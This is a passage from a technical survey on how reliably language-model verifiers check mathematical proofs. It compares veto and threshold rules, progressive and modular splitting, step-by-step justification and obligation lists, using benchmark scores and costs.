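Each extra check lowers risk but also lowers coverage, and the user can choose the tradeoff. With the 10% blind spot, however, adding checks eventually makes both worse. Four checks give 29% coverage at 26% risk, while ten give 20% coverage at 36% risk.

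Barkallah and colleagues draw a related curve for proofs by varying the number of runs. The ROC curve, another common choice, plots retention against false acceptance. Unlike a risk–coverage curve, it does not depend on *p*. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) bases its theory of search with imperfect verifiers on the ROC curve.

In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv developed a way to choose a threshold that keeps risk below a stated limit with high probability. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that their guarantee covers new cases from the same distribution as the labelled data. A threshold chosen on olympiad proofs would not have that guarantee on research problems. The limit also applies to the average risk over all accepted answers, so a particular kind of false claim could still pass every time.

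### How many objections should it take?

A veto is the strictest of a family of rules that reject a proof after *m* objections in *n* checks. If the checks are independent, a correct proof survives with probability

Σ C(*n*, *j*) × (1 − *a*)ʲ × *a*ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = 0 to *m* − 1,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *n* checks object. Replacing *a* with *b* gives the chance that a wrong proof survives. For five checks at GPT-5-mini's rates, the results are:

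| Rule for five checks | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject after one objection | 195 | 3 | 98% |
| Reject after two | 283 | 34 | 89% |
| Reject after three (majority) | 298 | 153 | 66% |

The middle rule uses two more checks per proof than a veto over three checks. It is just as reliable, but it accepts 283 correct proofs instead of 231.

The best rule depends on how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection. With one objection in five checks, the odds that the proof is correct are 2.9 to 1. With none, they are 62 to 1. A veto over five checks is therefore the best of these rules if a false acceptance is between 2.9 and 62 times as bad as a false rejection. Below that range, the system should tolerate one objection, and above it, even five approvals are not enough to accept the proof.

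By the same calculation, a veto with 16 independent checks is justified only if a false acceptance is more than 100,000 times as bad as a false rejection. Yet the audit of NVIDIA's system supports requiring 16 perfect scores. When Moshkov and colleagues accepted proofs with at least 14 perfect scores out of 16, the false-acceptance rate rose from about 1% to 17%, and about one more wrong proof was accepted for each correct proof recovered. Reliability on the audited proofs would have fallen from 92% to about 63%.

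If checks with GPT-5-mini's rates were independent, a wrong proof would almost never get 14 approvals out of 16. In the audit, about one in six wrong proofs did. The case for letting any one of many checks reject a proof therefore depends on the checks not being independent.

More verdicts can also help by allowing a finer choice of threshold. With one verdict, a system can only follow it or ignore it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) tabulates results from Nie and colleagues, who limited gpt-oss-120b's false rejections to 5%. On their Putnam and research-level collections, following a single verdict exceeded that limit, so the system had to accept every solution, but 16 verdicts allowed a threshold that caught more than a third of the wrong ones. On Hard2Verify, the extra verdicts raised detection from 54% to 69%.

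A veto can't be adjusted this way, and its results can be erratic near the limit. Nie and colleagues repeatedly drew 16 verdicts at random from a pool of 64 for each solution. On Hard2Verify, a veto over gpt-oss-120b's verdicts kept false rejections below the 10% limit in some draws and exceeded it in others.

### Searching through many candidates

A solver that writes candidates until one passes gives the verifier many chances to make a mistake. Let *f* be the chance that a wrong proof passes the whole filter. If a problem has *N* candidates and none is correct, the chance that at least one passes is

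1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ.

With 20 candidates and a false-acceptance rate of 10%, the system returns a wrong proof 88% of the time. At a rate of 1%, it does so 18% of the time. To return a wrong proof less than 5% of the time, the system needs a false-acceptance rate no higher than about 0.26%, which would take six independent checks by GPT-5-mini. With the 10% blind spot, the false-acceptance rate can't fall below 10%, so no number of checks would bring the chance of returning a wrong proof below 88%.

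This formula treats the candidates as independent. If all 20 make the same mistake, the verifier accepts or rejects them together, and the chance of a false acceptance is closer to that for a single candidate. But if the verifier consistently misses that mistake, the system will return a wrong proof almost every time it tries that problem.

On problems that the solver sometimes gets right, extra candidates raise coverage without raising reliability. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted candidates. If *s* is the chance that any one candidate passes, and *r* is the share of passing candidates that are correct, the chance of returning a correct solution is

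*r* × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

As *N* grows, this approaches *r* and never exceeds it. For example, if 5% of the candidates for a problem are correct and GPT-5-mini runs three independent checks, one candidate leads to a correct proof 4% of the time, a wrong proof 4% of the time and no proof otherwise. Twenty candidates lead to a correct proof 40% of the time, a wrong one 39% of the time and no proof 21% of the time. Reliability is 51% in both cases.

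Over a whole set of problems, reliability can fall as more attempts are allowed. Easy problems yield a correct solution within a few attempts, so the later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where false acceptances are more likely. Stroebl and colleagues observed this with short programming tasks in a paper first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They used each task's original tests as the verifier and a larger set of hidden tests to judge whether the programs were actually correct. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if compute use was ignored. When the harm was set high enough, the best number for some models was zero.

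The ceiling on reliability that Stroebl and colleagues found applies to any domain with an imperfect verifier, but their figure of five attempts does not generalize. Their verifier never rejected a correct program, whereas most proof verifiers sometimes reject correct proofs. The best number of attempts also varied widely between models at lower costs, for reasons they could not identify.

In a later paper that builds on this work, Iyengar found that the right strictness depends on the number of attempts. One experiment used a language model to filter software repairs. With a single attempt per task, filtering reduced the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct repairs and there were no other attempts to use instead. The best results came from using no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more. This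 comparison counts an abstention as no better than a wrong repair. Where a wrong answer is worse than none, filtering can help even with a single attempt.

Iyengar also examined how the verifier's error rate changes with the solver. Stroebl and colleagues had found that, among programs that pass the tests, those by weaker models are more often wrong. Iyengar instead measured the share of wrong programs that pass, which ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs, but the ones it does write are harder to catch. In the notation used here, *p* and *b* both rise as the solver improves, so a value of *b* measured on one solver's mistakes may be too low for a stronger solver.

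Iyengar corrected for this in verifiers that give scores. With 16 of 19 scoring models, wrong answers by the stronger of two Llama models passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers by the weaker one. The difference disappeared once Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each solver's correct answers passed. A panel of repeated checks can be adjusted in a similar but coarser way, by changing how many objections it takes to reject a proof, but only if someone measures the rates again for each new solver.

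## Does it help to check a proof in parts?

A model that repeats the same check often repeats the same mistake. One way to vary the checks without changing the model is to direct each one to a different part of the proof. Huang and colleagues found that this works about as well as twelve checks of the whole proof and takes much less compute. Part of the saving comes from stopping at the first error, however, and other researchers have had mixed results from splitting alone.

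### Three ways to arrange the checks

Huang and colleagues describe three methods of pessimistic verification, which differ in how much of the proof each check covers.

The simple method sends the whole proof to the model *n* times with the same instructions. The reviews differ only because the model chooses its words partly at random.

The vertical method splits the proof into chunks of at most *k* lines and checks each chunk once. Each request to the model contains the problem, the full proof, the chunk and an instruction to look for errors only in that chunk. The model therefore goes through the proof once, but in more detail.

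The progressive method starts with the whole proof and moves to smaller and smaller parts:

1. Check the whole proof.
2. If the model finds no error, cut the proof in half and check each half, with the full proof still in view.
3. If neither half contains an error, check the quarters in the same way.
4. Continue for up to *n* passes, or until the parts reach a minimum length. Accept the proof if no check has found an error.

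The procedure stops if any pass finds an error. The first pass is a single check and each later pass doubles the number, so n passes involve at most 2ⁿ − 1 checks. Huang and colleagues mostly used three passes, or at most seven checks, with a minimum of six lines per part. Their published code, THUNLP-MT's *pverify*, also uses these settings by default, and its vertical method uses chunks of seven lines.

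The instructions for checking a whole proof require the model to confirm that the solution reaches the conclusion the problem asks for. The instructions for checking a part leave this out and cover only calculations, the use of theorems, and unjustified assumptions. Both sets tell the model to overlook small errors that are easy to fix.

### Tracing a hidden error

This invented proof is meant to show that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 24 for every odd number *n*:

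1. *n*³ − *n* = (*n* − 1) × *n* × (*n* + 1).
2. The factors are three consecutive integers.
3. Since *n* is odd, *n* − 1 and *n* + 1 are both even.
4. So *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 4.
5. One of any three consecutive integers is divisible by 3.
6. So *n*³ − *n* is also divisible by 6.
7. A number divisible by both 4 and 6 is divisible by 4 × 6 = 24.
8. So *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 24.

Line 7 is false, because 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6. The conclusion is still true, because *n* − 1 and *n* + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one is divisible by 4 and their product by 8. A model that has already learned the result may therefore miss the error.

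With three passes and a minimum of two lines per part, the progressive method might go like this:

| Pass | Lines checked | Result | Calls so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | The model recognizes a true result and misses the error | 1 |
| 2 | 1–4, 5–8 | The model takes line 7 for a routine step | 3 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | The model tries line 7 on the number 12 and objects | 7 |

Checking the proof would have taken three calls if the model had noticed the error in the second pass, and only one if it had noticed it in the first. A corrected version would be accepted only after all seven calls. The vertical method with two-line chunks would make four calls for either version.

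### The test collections

Huang and colleagues tested their methods on three collections, including two discussed in earlier sections, IMO-GradingBench (300 solutions) and Hard2Verify (all 200 solutions).

The researchers built the third benchmark, QiuZhen-Bench, themselves. It contains 1,054 problems from 143 exam papers from the S.-T. Yau College Student Mathematics Contest (since 2010) and the doctoral qualifying exams of Qiuzhen College at Tsinghua University (since 2023). The problems cover university subjects such as analysis, algebra, topology and theoretical physics. GPT-5 extracted them from the exam files, and the researchers found no mistakes in spot checks.

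The labels are less reliable than the problems. GPT-5-mini wrote solutions to 300 of the problems, and GPT-5 judged them with the progressive method, so a verifier's score on this collection measures how well it agrees with GPT-5. Suppose 100 solutions are wrong, GPT-5 finds errors in 90 of them, and a weaker model finds errors in 60 of those 90 and in none of the other ten. The weaker model's true detection rate is 60%, but the labels would put it at 67%. They would also count its acceptance of the other ten as correct. If GPT-5 rejected a correct solution, a weaker model that also rejected it would be marked right. And since the labels come from the progressive method, they may favour that method over a single check.

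Huang and colleagues defend the labels with a manual review, which found that most of GPT-5's disputed objections had some basis. But that review covered olympiad problems, and it could not show how many errors GPT-5 had missed. The labels may also vary between experiments, because THUNLP-MT instructs users to generate new solutions and judge them with a strong verifier before running the benchmark.

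### Scores and costs

Huang and colleagues compared a single check of the whole proof with the progressive method on all three collections. The progressive method raised the detection rate and balanced F1 of most models and lowered retention slightly. Weaker models gained more in balanced F1, but their retention also fell more.

For two models, Huang and colleagues also measured the cost per proof, again weighting tokens by price.

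| Model and method | Balanced F1 | Weighted tokens | Seconds | US cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one check | 78% | 2,976 | 6.2 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5-mini, simple, 12 checks | 87% | 35,676 | 78.6 | 7.14 |
| GPT-5-mini, progressive, 3 passes | 85% | 7,147 | 14.8 | 1.43 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, one check | 52% | 3,089 | 12.6 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, simple, 12 checks | 77% | 40,667 | 127.0 | 1.75 |
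| Qwen3-30B-A3B, progressive, 3 passes | 79% | 11,680 | 31.2 | 0.49 |

With GPT-5-mini, twelve whole-proof checks scored two points higher than the progressive method but cost five times as much. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open-weight model, the progressive method scored two points higher at a little over a quarter of the cost. A two-point gap is too small to rank the methods on collections of a few hundred proofs, but the difference in cost is clear. The progressive method was also cheaper when Huang and colleagues used each method as a filter inside a solver.

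The small model improved so much that its progressive checks matched a single check by GPT-5-mini. They cost slightly less but took five times as long.

The comparison with twelve repeats somewhat favors the progressive method, though. Twelve checks by GPT-5-mini used twelve times as many tokens as one, so the system must have run all twelve even when an early one found an error. The progressive method stops after any pass that finds an error, and repeated checking could do the same if the checks ran one at a time. Suppose a quarter of the proofs are correct and go through all twelve checks, while the wrong ones go through three on average. Each proof would then need about five checks and cost roughly 3.2 cents. The progressive method would still be cheaper, but by a factor of two instead of five.

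Huang and colleagues also tried using the extra tokens for longer reasoning in a single check, which Pandit and colleagues had found helpful with a different model. They could test this only with GPT-5-mini, whose reasoning effort is adjustable. Both the simple and the progressive method improved performance more per token than longer reasoning, and they took less time because the model can run several checks at once.

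### Who pays for the later passes

As with whole-proof checks run one after another, early stopping saves money only on proofs that the verifier rejects. With three passes, the expected number of calls is

1 + 2*s*₁ + 4*s*₂,

where *s*₁ is the chance that a proof passes the first check and *s*₂ is the chance that it passes the second round as well. GPT-5-mini's rates from the previous section give *s*₁ directly and narrow *s*₂ to a range, since it cannot be higher than *s*₁ or lower than the share of proofs finally accepted. If the proofs are long enough for all three passes, a wrong one needs between 2.4 and 3.0 calls on average, and a correct one between 6.2 and 6.5.

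The average number of verifier calls per proof therefore depends on how good the solver is. It is between 3.4 and 3.9 if a quarter of the candidate proofs are correct, and about six if 90% are. Both human-graded collections consist mostly of wrong solutions, which suits a method that stops early. Stopping early will save fewer calls as solvers improve.

The vertical method has no early stopping, so it checks every chunk even if one check of the whole proof would have revealed an obvious error. Each call also includes the full proof. With chunks of seven lines, a 70-line proof takes ten calls. A 140-line proof takes 20 calls, each with twice as much text, so the total amount of text is four times as large. Many of these calls cover routine passages with little to check. Larger chunks would reduce the waste, but Huang and colleagues found that the chunks had to be fairly small for the method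 to help. The method's results also varied more between collections than those of the other two methods.

The progressive method limits the number of calls, but it checks long proofs less closely. After three passes, the smallest parts of a 140-line proof are still 35 lines long. Two more passes would reduce them to about nine lines and raise the maximum from seven calls to 31.

### Is the splitting responsible?

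The progressive method differs from simple repetition in the size of the parts it checks, its instructions and its early stopping. Huang and colleagues suggest that close attention to detail is one reason for its efficiency, but their efficiency figures don't separate the effects of these differences. Two other studies tested splitting more directly and got opposite results.

Barkallah and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini the solutions in Hard2Verify, which have 9.3 steps on average. The model judged either all the steps of a solution in a single call, or each step in its own call with the whole solution in view. Judging the steps separately led to fewer unfounded objections but missed more errors. It found as large a share of the wrong steps as the single call only after the researchers repeated it six times and combined the objections, which took about 56 calls per solution. The results were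 even worse when each call included only the problem and one step.

This counts against the idea that many small checks are inherently better. It is weaker evidence about verdicts on whole proofs, because Hard2Verify also labels a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake. A model that judges one step at a time may assume the earlier steps are correct and approve a step that inherits an error. That lowers its score on steps, but the proof is still rejected if the model flags the original mistake.

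Sun found that splitting proofs helped. The same OpenAI model judged 21 proofs of research-level problems, both as a whole and one sentence at a time. Over three trials, it was right about 18 proofs when it went sentence by sentence, compared with an average of 15.3 when it judged them whole. It accepted 9 of the 11 correct proofs instead of 7.3, and rejected 9 of the 10 wrong ones instead of 8. It is surprising that it accepted more correct proofs, since more checks give the model more chances to object. But the total difference is fewer than three proofs. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly after a single request to find flaws or gaps, though Sun suspects that the model's training data included material about these problems.

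The size of the parts may explain some of the disagreement with Barkallah and colleagues. In Huang and colleagues' progressive method, each part is at least six lines long, which is often enough to include both a claim and the reasons given for it, while a single step may be too short for both.

### Errors between the parts

Splitting a proof by line count ignores the structure of the argument. A line may hold a short formula or a whole paragraph, and a cut can separate a claim from its justification. The model is still given the full proof, so it can look up the missing context, but only if it detects that something is missing.

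Barkallah and colleagues describe an error of this kind in a solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An early result established that a set *S* could not contain both a number *d* and its negative, −*d*. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all nonzero elements of *S* had the same sign. The set containing 2 and −3 satisfies the first statement but not the second. The early result may be sound, and the later lemma would follow if the stronger statement were true, so the error appears only when someone compares what the proof established with what it later used. Barkallah and colleagues' verifier caught it because their method rewrites a proof as self-contained modules and puts the earlier result next to the argument that relies on it.

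Omissions are another difficulty, though a check on one part can find those that leave a visible gap within a few lines. One IMO-GradingBench problem was to find all functions on the integers that satisfy a certain equation. The solution showed that, in the remaining cases, the smallest positive number at which the function is zero must be 2 or 3. It then assumed, without proof, that the function is zero exactly at the multiples of that number. The five functions it listed all satisfy the equation, but it never ruled out others. GPT-5 found this gap while checking a part of the solution, although the human graders had given the solution full marks.

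A missing case is harder to catch by checking parts, because no line contains the error. For example, a proof about all whole numbers might cover the odd numbers and the multiples of four but leave out 2, 6, 10 and so on, yet every part of it may be correct. A flawless proof of the wrong statement poses the same problem. In Huang and colleagues' methods, only the instructions for checking a whole proof include confirming that the solution reaches the required conclusion. The vertical method never uses those instructions, and the progressive method uses them only once, in the first pass. Its later checks concentrate on the lines that are there.

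*Proof Verification Is Obligation Coverage* raises the same objection to splitting by text. It proposes that the verifier first list what the proof has to establish, such as every case, the conditions of each theorem and the link to the conclusion, and then check each item. The results so far do not show that this is better overall. On 300 solutions from IMO-GradingBench, the progressive method remained the most accurate, and 90% of its verdicts were correct. Rejecting every solution would score roughly 75%, since only about a quarter of the full collection is correct. On the first 50 solutions, one version of the new method raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, a difference of four solutions.

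## Can a verifier demand that every step be justified?

The checks described so far accept a proof if they find no error in it. A stricter verifier accepts a proof only if it finds a justification for every step, so a step that the model can neither refute nor confirm is enough to block the proof. This standard should stop more plausible-looking errors, but it may also stop correct steps that the model lacks the background to confirm.

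Three methods from 2026 work towards requiring a justification for every step. Barkallah and colleagues rewrite a proof as self-contained modules and check each one. Sun has a model write out a detailed derivation of every step. *Proof Verification Is Obligation Coverage* proposes listing everything the proof has to establish. In all three, a language model still decides whether a justification is good enough, whereas in Lean a program decides.

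### Rewriting a proof as modules

Barkallah and colleagues call their format pseudo-formalization because it follows the structure of a formal proof but uses ordinary mathematical language. A pseudo-formal proof is a series of modules, each stating its premises, its conclusion and a proof. A nested module inherits the assumptions of the module containing it, as a lemma does from the proposition it serves. Each module also names the modules whose conclusions it uses. These references must not form a loop, or two lemmas could each be used to prove the other.

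Verification has four stages:

1. A language model rewrites the original proof as modules. Its instructions forbid it to repair or strengthen the argument. The model then compares the modules with the original and tries again if they differ in meaning.
2. The model checks each module in a separate call, which Barkallah and colleagues call block verification. It receives the module's premises, conclusion and proof, along with the statements of the modules that the proof relies on, but not their proofs. It takes those statements as true and checks whether the proof uses them correctly.
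3. The model goes through the objections with the original proof in view. It drops those that are too minor to matter or that apply only to the rewritten version. This stage is called calibration, and the user can set how strict it is.
4. The system repeats this whole process *k* times and accepts the proof only if every run accepts it.

If every module passes, checking each one on the assumption that the other modules' statements are true leaves no gap. The modules that rely on no others are proved by their own proofs. The modules that rely only on those are then proved too, and so on up to the theorem.

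In the solution to the 2024 olympiad problem from the previous section, for example, one module proves that a set *S* cannot contain both *d* and −*d*. The check of Lemma 5.1 assumes this without rechecking its proof. But the lemma's proof needs the stronger claim that all nonzero elements of *S* have the same sign, so the model gave the lemma a score of zero. At calibration, the objection would be dismissed only if the original solution proved the stronger claim elsewhere.

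Separate modules also keep each check short. If no module is longer than *L* characters and the nesting is at most *D* levels deep, one check reads at most about

*L* × (*L* + *D* + 1)

characters, however long the whole proof is. The total amount of reading then grows in proportion to the number of modules. In the vertical method of Huang and colleagues, by contrast, it grows with the square of the length. Barkallah and colleagues expect shorter inputs to help because language models become less accurate as their input grows. In their tests on competition problems, the module checks did stay the same size as solutions got longer. The comparisons with the original proof did not share this advantage, since each one included the whole original. In total, they read more than twice as much text as the module checks.

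### What the modules gained

Barkallah and colleagues compared their method with a single call that judges every step of a solution. They ran both methods on Hard2Verify with GPT-5.4 mini, up to eight times each, and counted a step as wrong if any run objected to it. With eight runs, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but their method raised 28% fewer false flags per solution.

The results for whole solutions were mixed. The modules caught many more of the wrong solutions, but their rejections were not consistently more likely to be correct. This is compatible with the drop in false flags, because only 42 of the 200 solutions are correct and a false flag in a wrong solution doesn't change the verdict. A correct solution is rejected whether it receives one false flag or five. The 28% figure therefore doesn't show that a filter based on modules would keep more correct proofs.

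Barkallah and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. A single call that judged the solution with the modules in view still did better than the plain check, so the rewriting helps even without separate module checks. When they kept every objection from the module checks, without calibration, the results were worse than those of the plain check, which means many of the objections must have been unfounded. Calibration filters these objections, but the model also regrades the original steps and can report errors that the module checks missed. Part of the method's success may come from this extra look at the whole proof.

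Barkallah and colleagues built ArxivMathGradingBench, a collection of 100 research mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. One author, for example, reported that the proof of a lemma had ignored one of two equations defining a set, and that the paper's main result might not be true. The verifier receives the uncorrected paper and has to locate the error.

Even with eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors. The modules did better than the plain check, including with a smaller and a larger version of GPT-5.4 in a test on 35 of the papers. The true share of missed errors may be higher than 40%, because a verifier gets credit for naming the right theorem, or any passage inside its proof, whatever objection it raises. Precision is also uncertain, since some objections that match no known error may be right. Every paper has a known error,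 so the collection can't be used to measure how often either method would reject a correct paper.

A smaller collection, FirstProofGradingBench, also requires the verifier to give the right reason for its verdict. It uses AI-written proofs from *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), a test on problems that arose in mathematicians' own research. Two or three mathematicians had refereed each proof, and Barkallah and colleagues kept 16 on which the referees agreed. Thirteen of these are flawed, with 24 distinct errors in total, and three are correct.

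For these proofs, they switched to GPT-5.5 and made the instructions much stricter. For every outside theorem that a proof cited, the model had to look up the exact statement, check each condition, and object if it couldn't confirm one. They also made calibration stricter by letting the model dismiss an objection only if it could quote a passage of the original proof that supplied the missing reasoning. Disagreeing with the objection's mathematics was not enough.

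A single run with modules found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for a check of the whole proof. In both cases, about three quarters of the objections matched an error the referees had found. The whole-proof check had the same strict instructions about cited theorems, so the comparison measures the effect of the modules, not the stricter standard.

Repeating the whole-proof check barely increased the share of errors found, while repeating the module checks raised it from 66% to 71%. The whole-proof check seems to miss the same errors each time, which suggests that shared blind spots also occur with research proofs.

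These results come from only 24 errors, so the difference between 66% and 54% is about three errors. The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to decide which objections matched the referees' reports, and when they checked eight of the matches credited to the modules, they disagreed with two.

### Writing out every step

Sun asks the model to do more than judge each part. The model has to expand every step into a more detailed derivation that reaches the same conclusion by the same route. It also sorts the statements it uses by where they come from:

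- Local context comes from the proof itself and must still apply at that point. An assumption made for one case, for instance, expires when the case ends.
- External knowledge covers results from outside the proof that are not trivial. Each one needs an exact statement, a reason why it applies, and either a proof or a precise source.
- Background theory covers routine logic and algebra.

Sun illustrates this with the standard proof that √2 is irrational. One step concludes that *a* is even because *a*² is even. The step depends on the local context that *a*² is even and that *a* is an integer, which the step doesn't mention. It also depends on the external knowledge that any integer with an even square is even.

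Every step has one of three states. It begins as *open* and becomes *verified* when the derivation is complete and every outside result has support. It becomes *flawed* only if the model can identify a specific fault, such as a false statement, an invalid inference or a theorem whose conditions don't hold. If the model fails to justify a step, the step stays open. The model can split an open step into smaller ones and work on them separately.

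Before a step marked as flawed counts against the proof, the model checks in a new request whether the objection would invalidate the step or only concerns wording or a standard convention. If it wouldn't invalidate the step, the step becomes open again.

The process ends in one of three ways:

- The system accepts the proof when every step is verified.
- It rejects the proof when the second look confirms a flaw.
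- It also rejects the proof if the model resumes work five times in a row without verifying or splitting an open step.

The last rule makes the standard strict because it lets the system reject a proof without finding an error in it.

### Rejecting a proof without refuting it

A flawed proof by Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics research agent, shows why this could matter. The proof addresses Problem 7 of the first First Proof batch, which asks whether a certain kind of group can be the fundamental group of a certain kind of manifold. It uses the rule that if one space covers another twice over, its Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space, is twice as large. The rule holds for spaces made of finitely many pieces, but the proof applies a version of it to infinite ones.

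According to Sun, GPT-5.4 has difficulty refuting this version because counterexamples are scarce online. All three simpler methods Sun tried accepted the proof repeatedly. Under the stricter standard, the model doesn't need a counterexample. The general rule is treated as external knowledge, so the step can't count as verified until the model finds a proof of the rule or a source for it.

On the full set of 21 research-level proofs, Sun's method rejected all ten invalid proofs and accepted eight of the 11 valid ones. The whole-proof check from the previous section rejected eight of the invalid proofs. But Sun's method and the sentence-by-sentence check each gave 18 correct verdicts, because Sun's method, which demands explicit support, caught one more invalid proof and wrongly rejected one more valid one. Ten invalid proofs are also too few to establish a detection rate near 100%, since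 a verifier that catches only 74% of such proofs would still have a 5% chance of catching all ten.

Sun then ran another test on the flawed proof of Problem 7, after removing a second proof that relied on the first and adding an assumption that specialists would take for granted. The system rejected the proof in nine of ten runs. In the other run, the model marked the flawed step as verified at the start without checking it carefully. One miss in ten runs is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

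The rejections were not all well founded either. The model objected that the flawed claim contradicted other statements in the proof. It did, but the step was part of a proof by contradiction, which is supposed to reach one. A user who saw only the verdict would not know that the model's reason for it was poor.

The missed flaw points to a weakness in the method. Sun's rules are instructions to the model, and no program checks that a step marked verified has a complete derivation. The second look also covers only steps marked flawed, so it can catch unfounded objections but not unfounded approvals. Sun proposes a later version that would also look for faults in steps marked verified.

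Until then, running the whole procedure more than once might help. If each run had an independent 10% chance of missing the flaw, two runs would both miss it only 1% of the time. The extra run might not reject many more correct proofs, because Sun's method gave each proof the same verdict in all three of the main trials.

### Unstated conventions

The three valid proofs that Sun's method failed to verify all relied on something unstated. One was a correct Aletheia proof for Problem 7, which concerns groups inside a semisimple Lie group. Specialists in this area assume that such a Lie group is linear, meaning that matrices can represent its elements faithfully, though the general definition doesn't require this. The rest of the argument needed this assumption, but the proof never stated it and the model did not add it.

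The other two were proofs of Problem 10, which involves a positive semidefinite matrix. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, and the proofs took inverses that don't exist if it does. In practice, the matrices in this field have positive diagonal entries, so the human experts had accepted the proofs.

Sun describes these rejections as excessive rigor that reveals ambiguities in the problems. They could help an author, who could fix each proof by adding one sentence. But a filter that only accepts or rejects loses 27% of the valid proofs to these false rejections.

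Supplying the missing information can help. When Sun added the linearity assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, the model verified the proof of Problem 7. During that run, it first marked a step as flawed because a published theorem seemed to contradict one of the proof's formulas. The second look showed that the theorem concerned a different construction, so the step became open again, and the model later found support for it. Since Sun supplied both the assumption and the sketch, this run doesn't show whether the assumption alone would have been enough.

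A verifier can also add conventions itself, as *Theoria* does (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026). Gupta and colleagues tested this system with open-weight models. Theoria rewrites an answer as a chain of steps and requires each step to have a citation, a calculation or a fact from the problem. If a judge rejects a step because a premise is missing, the system can record the premise as a standard convention and continue. A language model decides whether the convention is appropriate.

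In the tests on graduate-level science questions, 54 accepted answers needed no added convention, and 52 of them (96%) matched the answer key. Another 51 answers passed only with an added convention, and 40 of those (78%) matched. Allowing conventions nearly doubled the number of accepted answers, but the additional ones were less reliable. The questions in the two groups differed, so the conventions may not have caused the errors.

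Some conventions are safer than others. In one calculation, Theoria set the speed of light to 1, which only fixes the units. In another case, it restricted a general question to quantum field theories, which changes the question. Assuming that a group is linear could be harmless in a specialist's problem but wrong in a problem about groups in general. A verifier needs to know the field to tell which conventions are safe, and Sun's model got stuck because it lacked that knowledge.

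Missing premises made up 44% of the problems that Theoria's judges reported, ahead of misapplied theorems (25%), invented citations (15%) and arithmetic errors (11%). The judges assigned these labels themselves, so the figures don't measure how often their objections were correct.

### Requirements that no step contains

Checking every step can't reveal a case that the proof leaves out. *Proof Verification Is Obligation Coverage* starts instead from what an acceptable proof would have to establish. Its method, Obligation-Covered Pessimistic Verification, works as follows:

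1. The verifier lists the proof's high-risk obligations. These include the conditions of each theorem it uses, the division into cases, results that it imports, and the link between the argument and the conclusion.
2. It checks these obligations and rejects the proof at the first one that fails.
3. It confirms that each objection concerns what the proof actually says.
4. As an option, it looks for fatal obligations that the list left out.

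In the previous section's example of a proof that leaves out the numbers 2, 6, 10 and so on, an obligation such as "every whole number belongs to one of the cases" would expose the gap. But if the verifier doesn't put that obligation on its list, the proof can fulfill every listed item and pass despite the gap, which is why the optional last stage matters.

Before the main check in their test on research proofs, Barkallah and colleagues have a model compare the original problem with what the proof establishes. The model flags any proof that adds an assumption, reaches a weaker conclusion or covers only some of the required cases.

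The results for obligation lists are mixed. One version got four more verdicts right on the first 50 solutions from IMO-GradingBench, but the progressive method did better on the larger sample of 300. Even if the new method corrected four verdicts and introduced no new errors, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided one time in eight. Its accuracy and F1 score on the 50 solutions were both 92%, which implies that about half of those solutions were correct.

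A separate audit reached 96% accuracy and accepted no wrong proofs, but the verifier had the grading rubric, which describes what a full solution must contain. Rubrics exist for olympiad problems, but for a new research problem, the verifier would have to work out the requirements itself.

### Errors in translation

All of these methods add a step in which a model restates the proof or its requirements. The model can make a correct proof look wrong by leaving out a condition or a justification, or make a wrong proof look correct by silently repairing a mistake.

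Barkallah and colleagues guard against this by comparing the modules with the original. On competition problems, the model gets at most three attempts at the rewrite. If the comparison still shows a difference after the third, the system proceeds anyway. Leaving out the comparison made the results only slightly worse and cut the cost by about a quarter, so serious translation errors may be uncommon in short competition solutions.

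Rewriting could be riskier for research proofs. To save money on FirstProofGradingBench, Barkallah and colleagues rewrote each proof once and reused that rewrite in every run. If the rewrite hides an error, the module checks may miss it no matter how many times they run. The team therefore added a check that compares the complete rewrite with the original, looking for problems such as dropped definitions and claims whose strength has changed, as when "almost every" becomes "every".

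With weaker models, translation can be the main obstacle, as it was in most of the completed runs that Gupta and colleagues examined. With the same judges, replacing only the model that wrote the chains raised the share of attempts with an accepted answer from 14.5% to 30%. They did not trace the failures in both versions, so it is unclear exactly what the new model did better.

Sun's method keeps the original wording of each step next to its expanded version, and the instructions forbid the model to verify a step by substituting a different argument. But the boundary between expanding an argument and replacing it is not always clear. In the successful run on Problem 7, the model could not find a result it needed in the required form, so it derived the result from a related theorem. That justified the step, but the more a verifier adds, the more its verdict depends on its own mathematics.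 Sun did not measure how often the model made mistakes in such additions.

### What a justification costs

With eight runs on Hard2Verify, the modules cost $1.32 per solution, compared with 15 cents for the plain check. Barkallah and colleagues spent more than half of the $1.32 on writing the modules and comparing them with the original solution, before checking any of the mathematics. For research papers, the modules cost $7.72 per paper, compared with 76 cents for the plain check.

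One run with modules therefore costs about as much as nine or ten runs of the plain check. Barkallah and colleagues argue that extra plain checks could not close the gap, because each new run also adds false flags. That is a good argument against simple repetition with a veto, but it doesn't rule out other ways to spend the money, such as longer reasoning or repeated checks of each objection, which worked well in Nie and colleagues' experiments.

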